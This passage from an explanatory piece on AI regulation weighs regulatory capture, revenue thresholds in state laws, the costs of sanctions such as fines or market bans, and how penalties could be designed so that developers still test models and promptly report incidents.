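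Heavy regulation can also help the largest firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors that a small competitor cannot. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called a federal regulation plan from Anthropic's chief executive "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The state laws partly address this problem by imposing their most expensive duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A licence that every developer needed before release would be harder to defend against this criticism.

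Sanctions might also slow useful work. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state's House, replied that governments built safeguards for cars, electricity and air travel without banning them, the Daily Herald reported. The comparison is fair, although those safeguards did sometimes delay products. The length of any delay depends on the sanction. A $1 million fine will hardly slow a leading developer, but if a developer is ordered to keep a model off the market, it could lose months of sales and its customers could miss out on a better product.

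Harsh penalties could also discourage developers from testing their models, if they must pay heavily whenever they find that a model is dangerous. Legislators could reduce this risk by fining a company much more for concealing an incident than for reporting one promptly. They would also need to penalise failure to monitor, because the present deadlines do not require a developer to report an incident it has not discovered.
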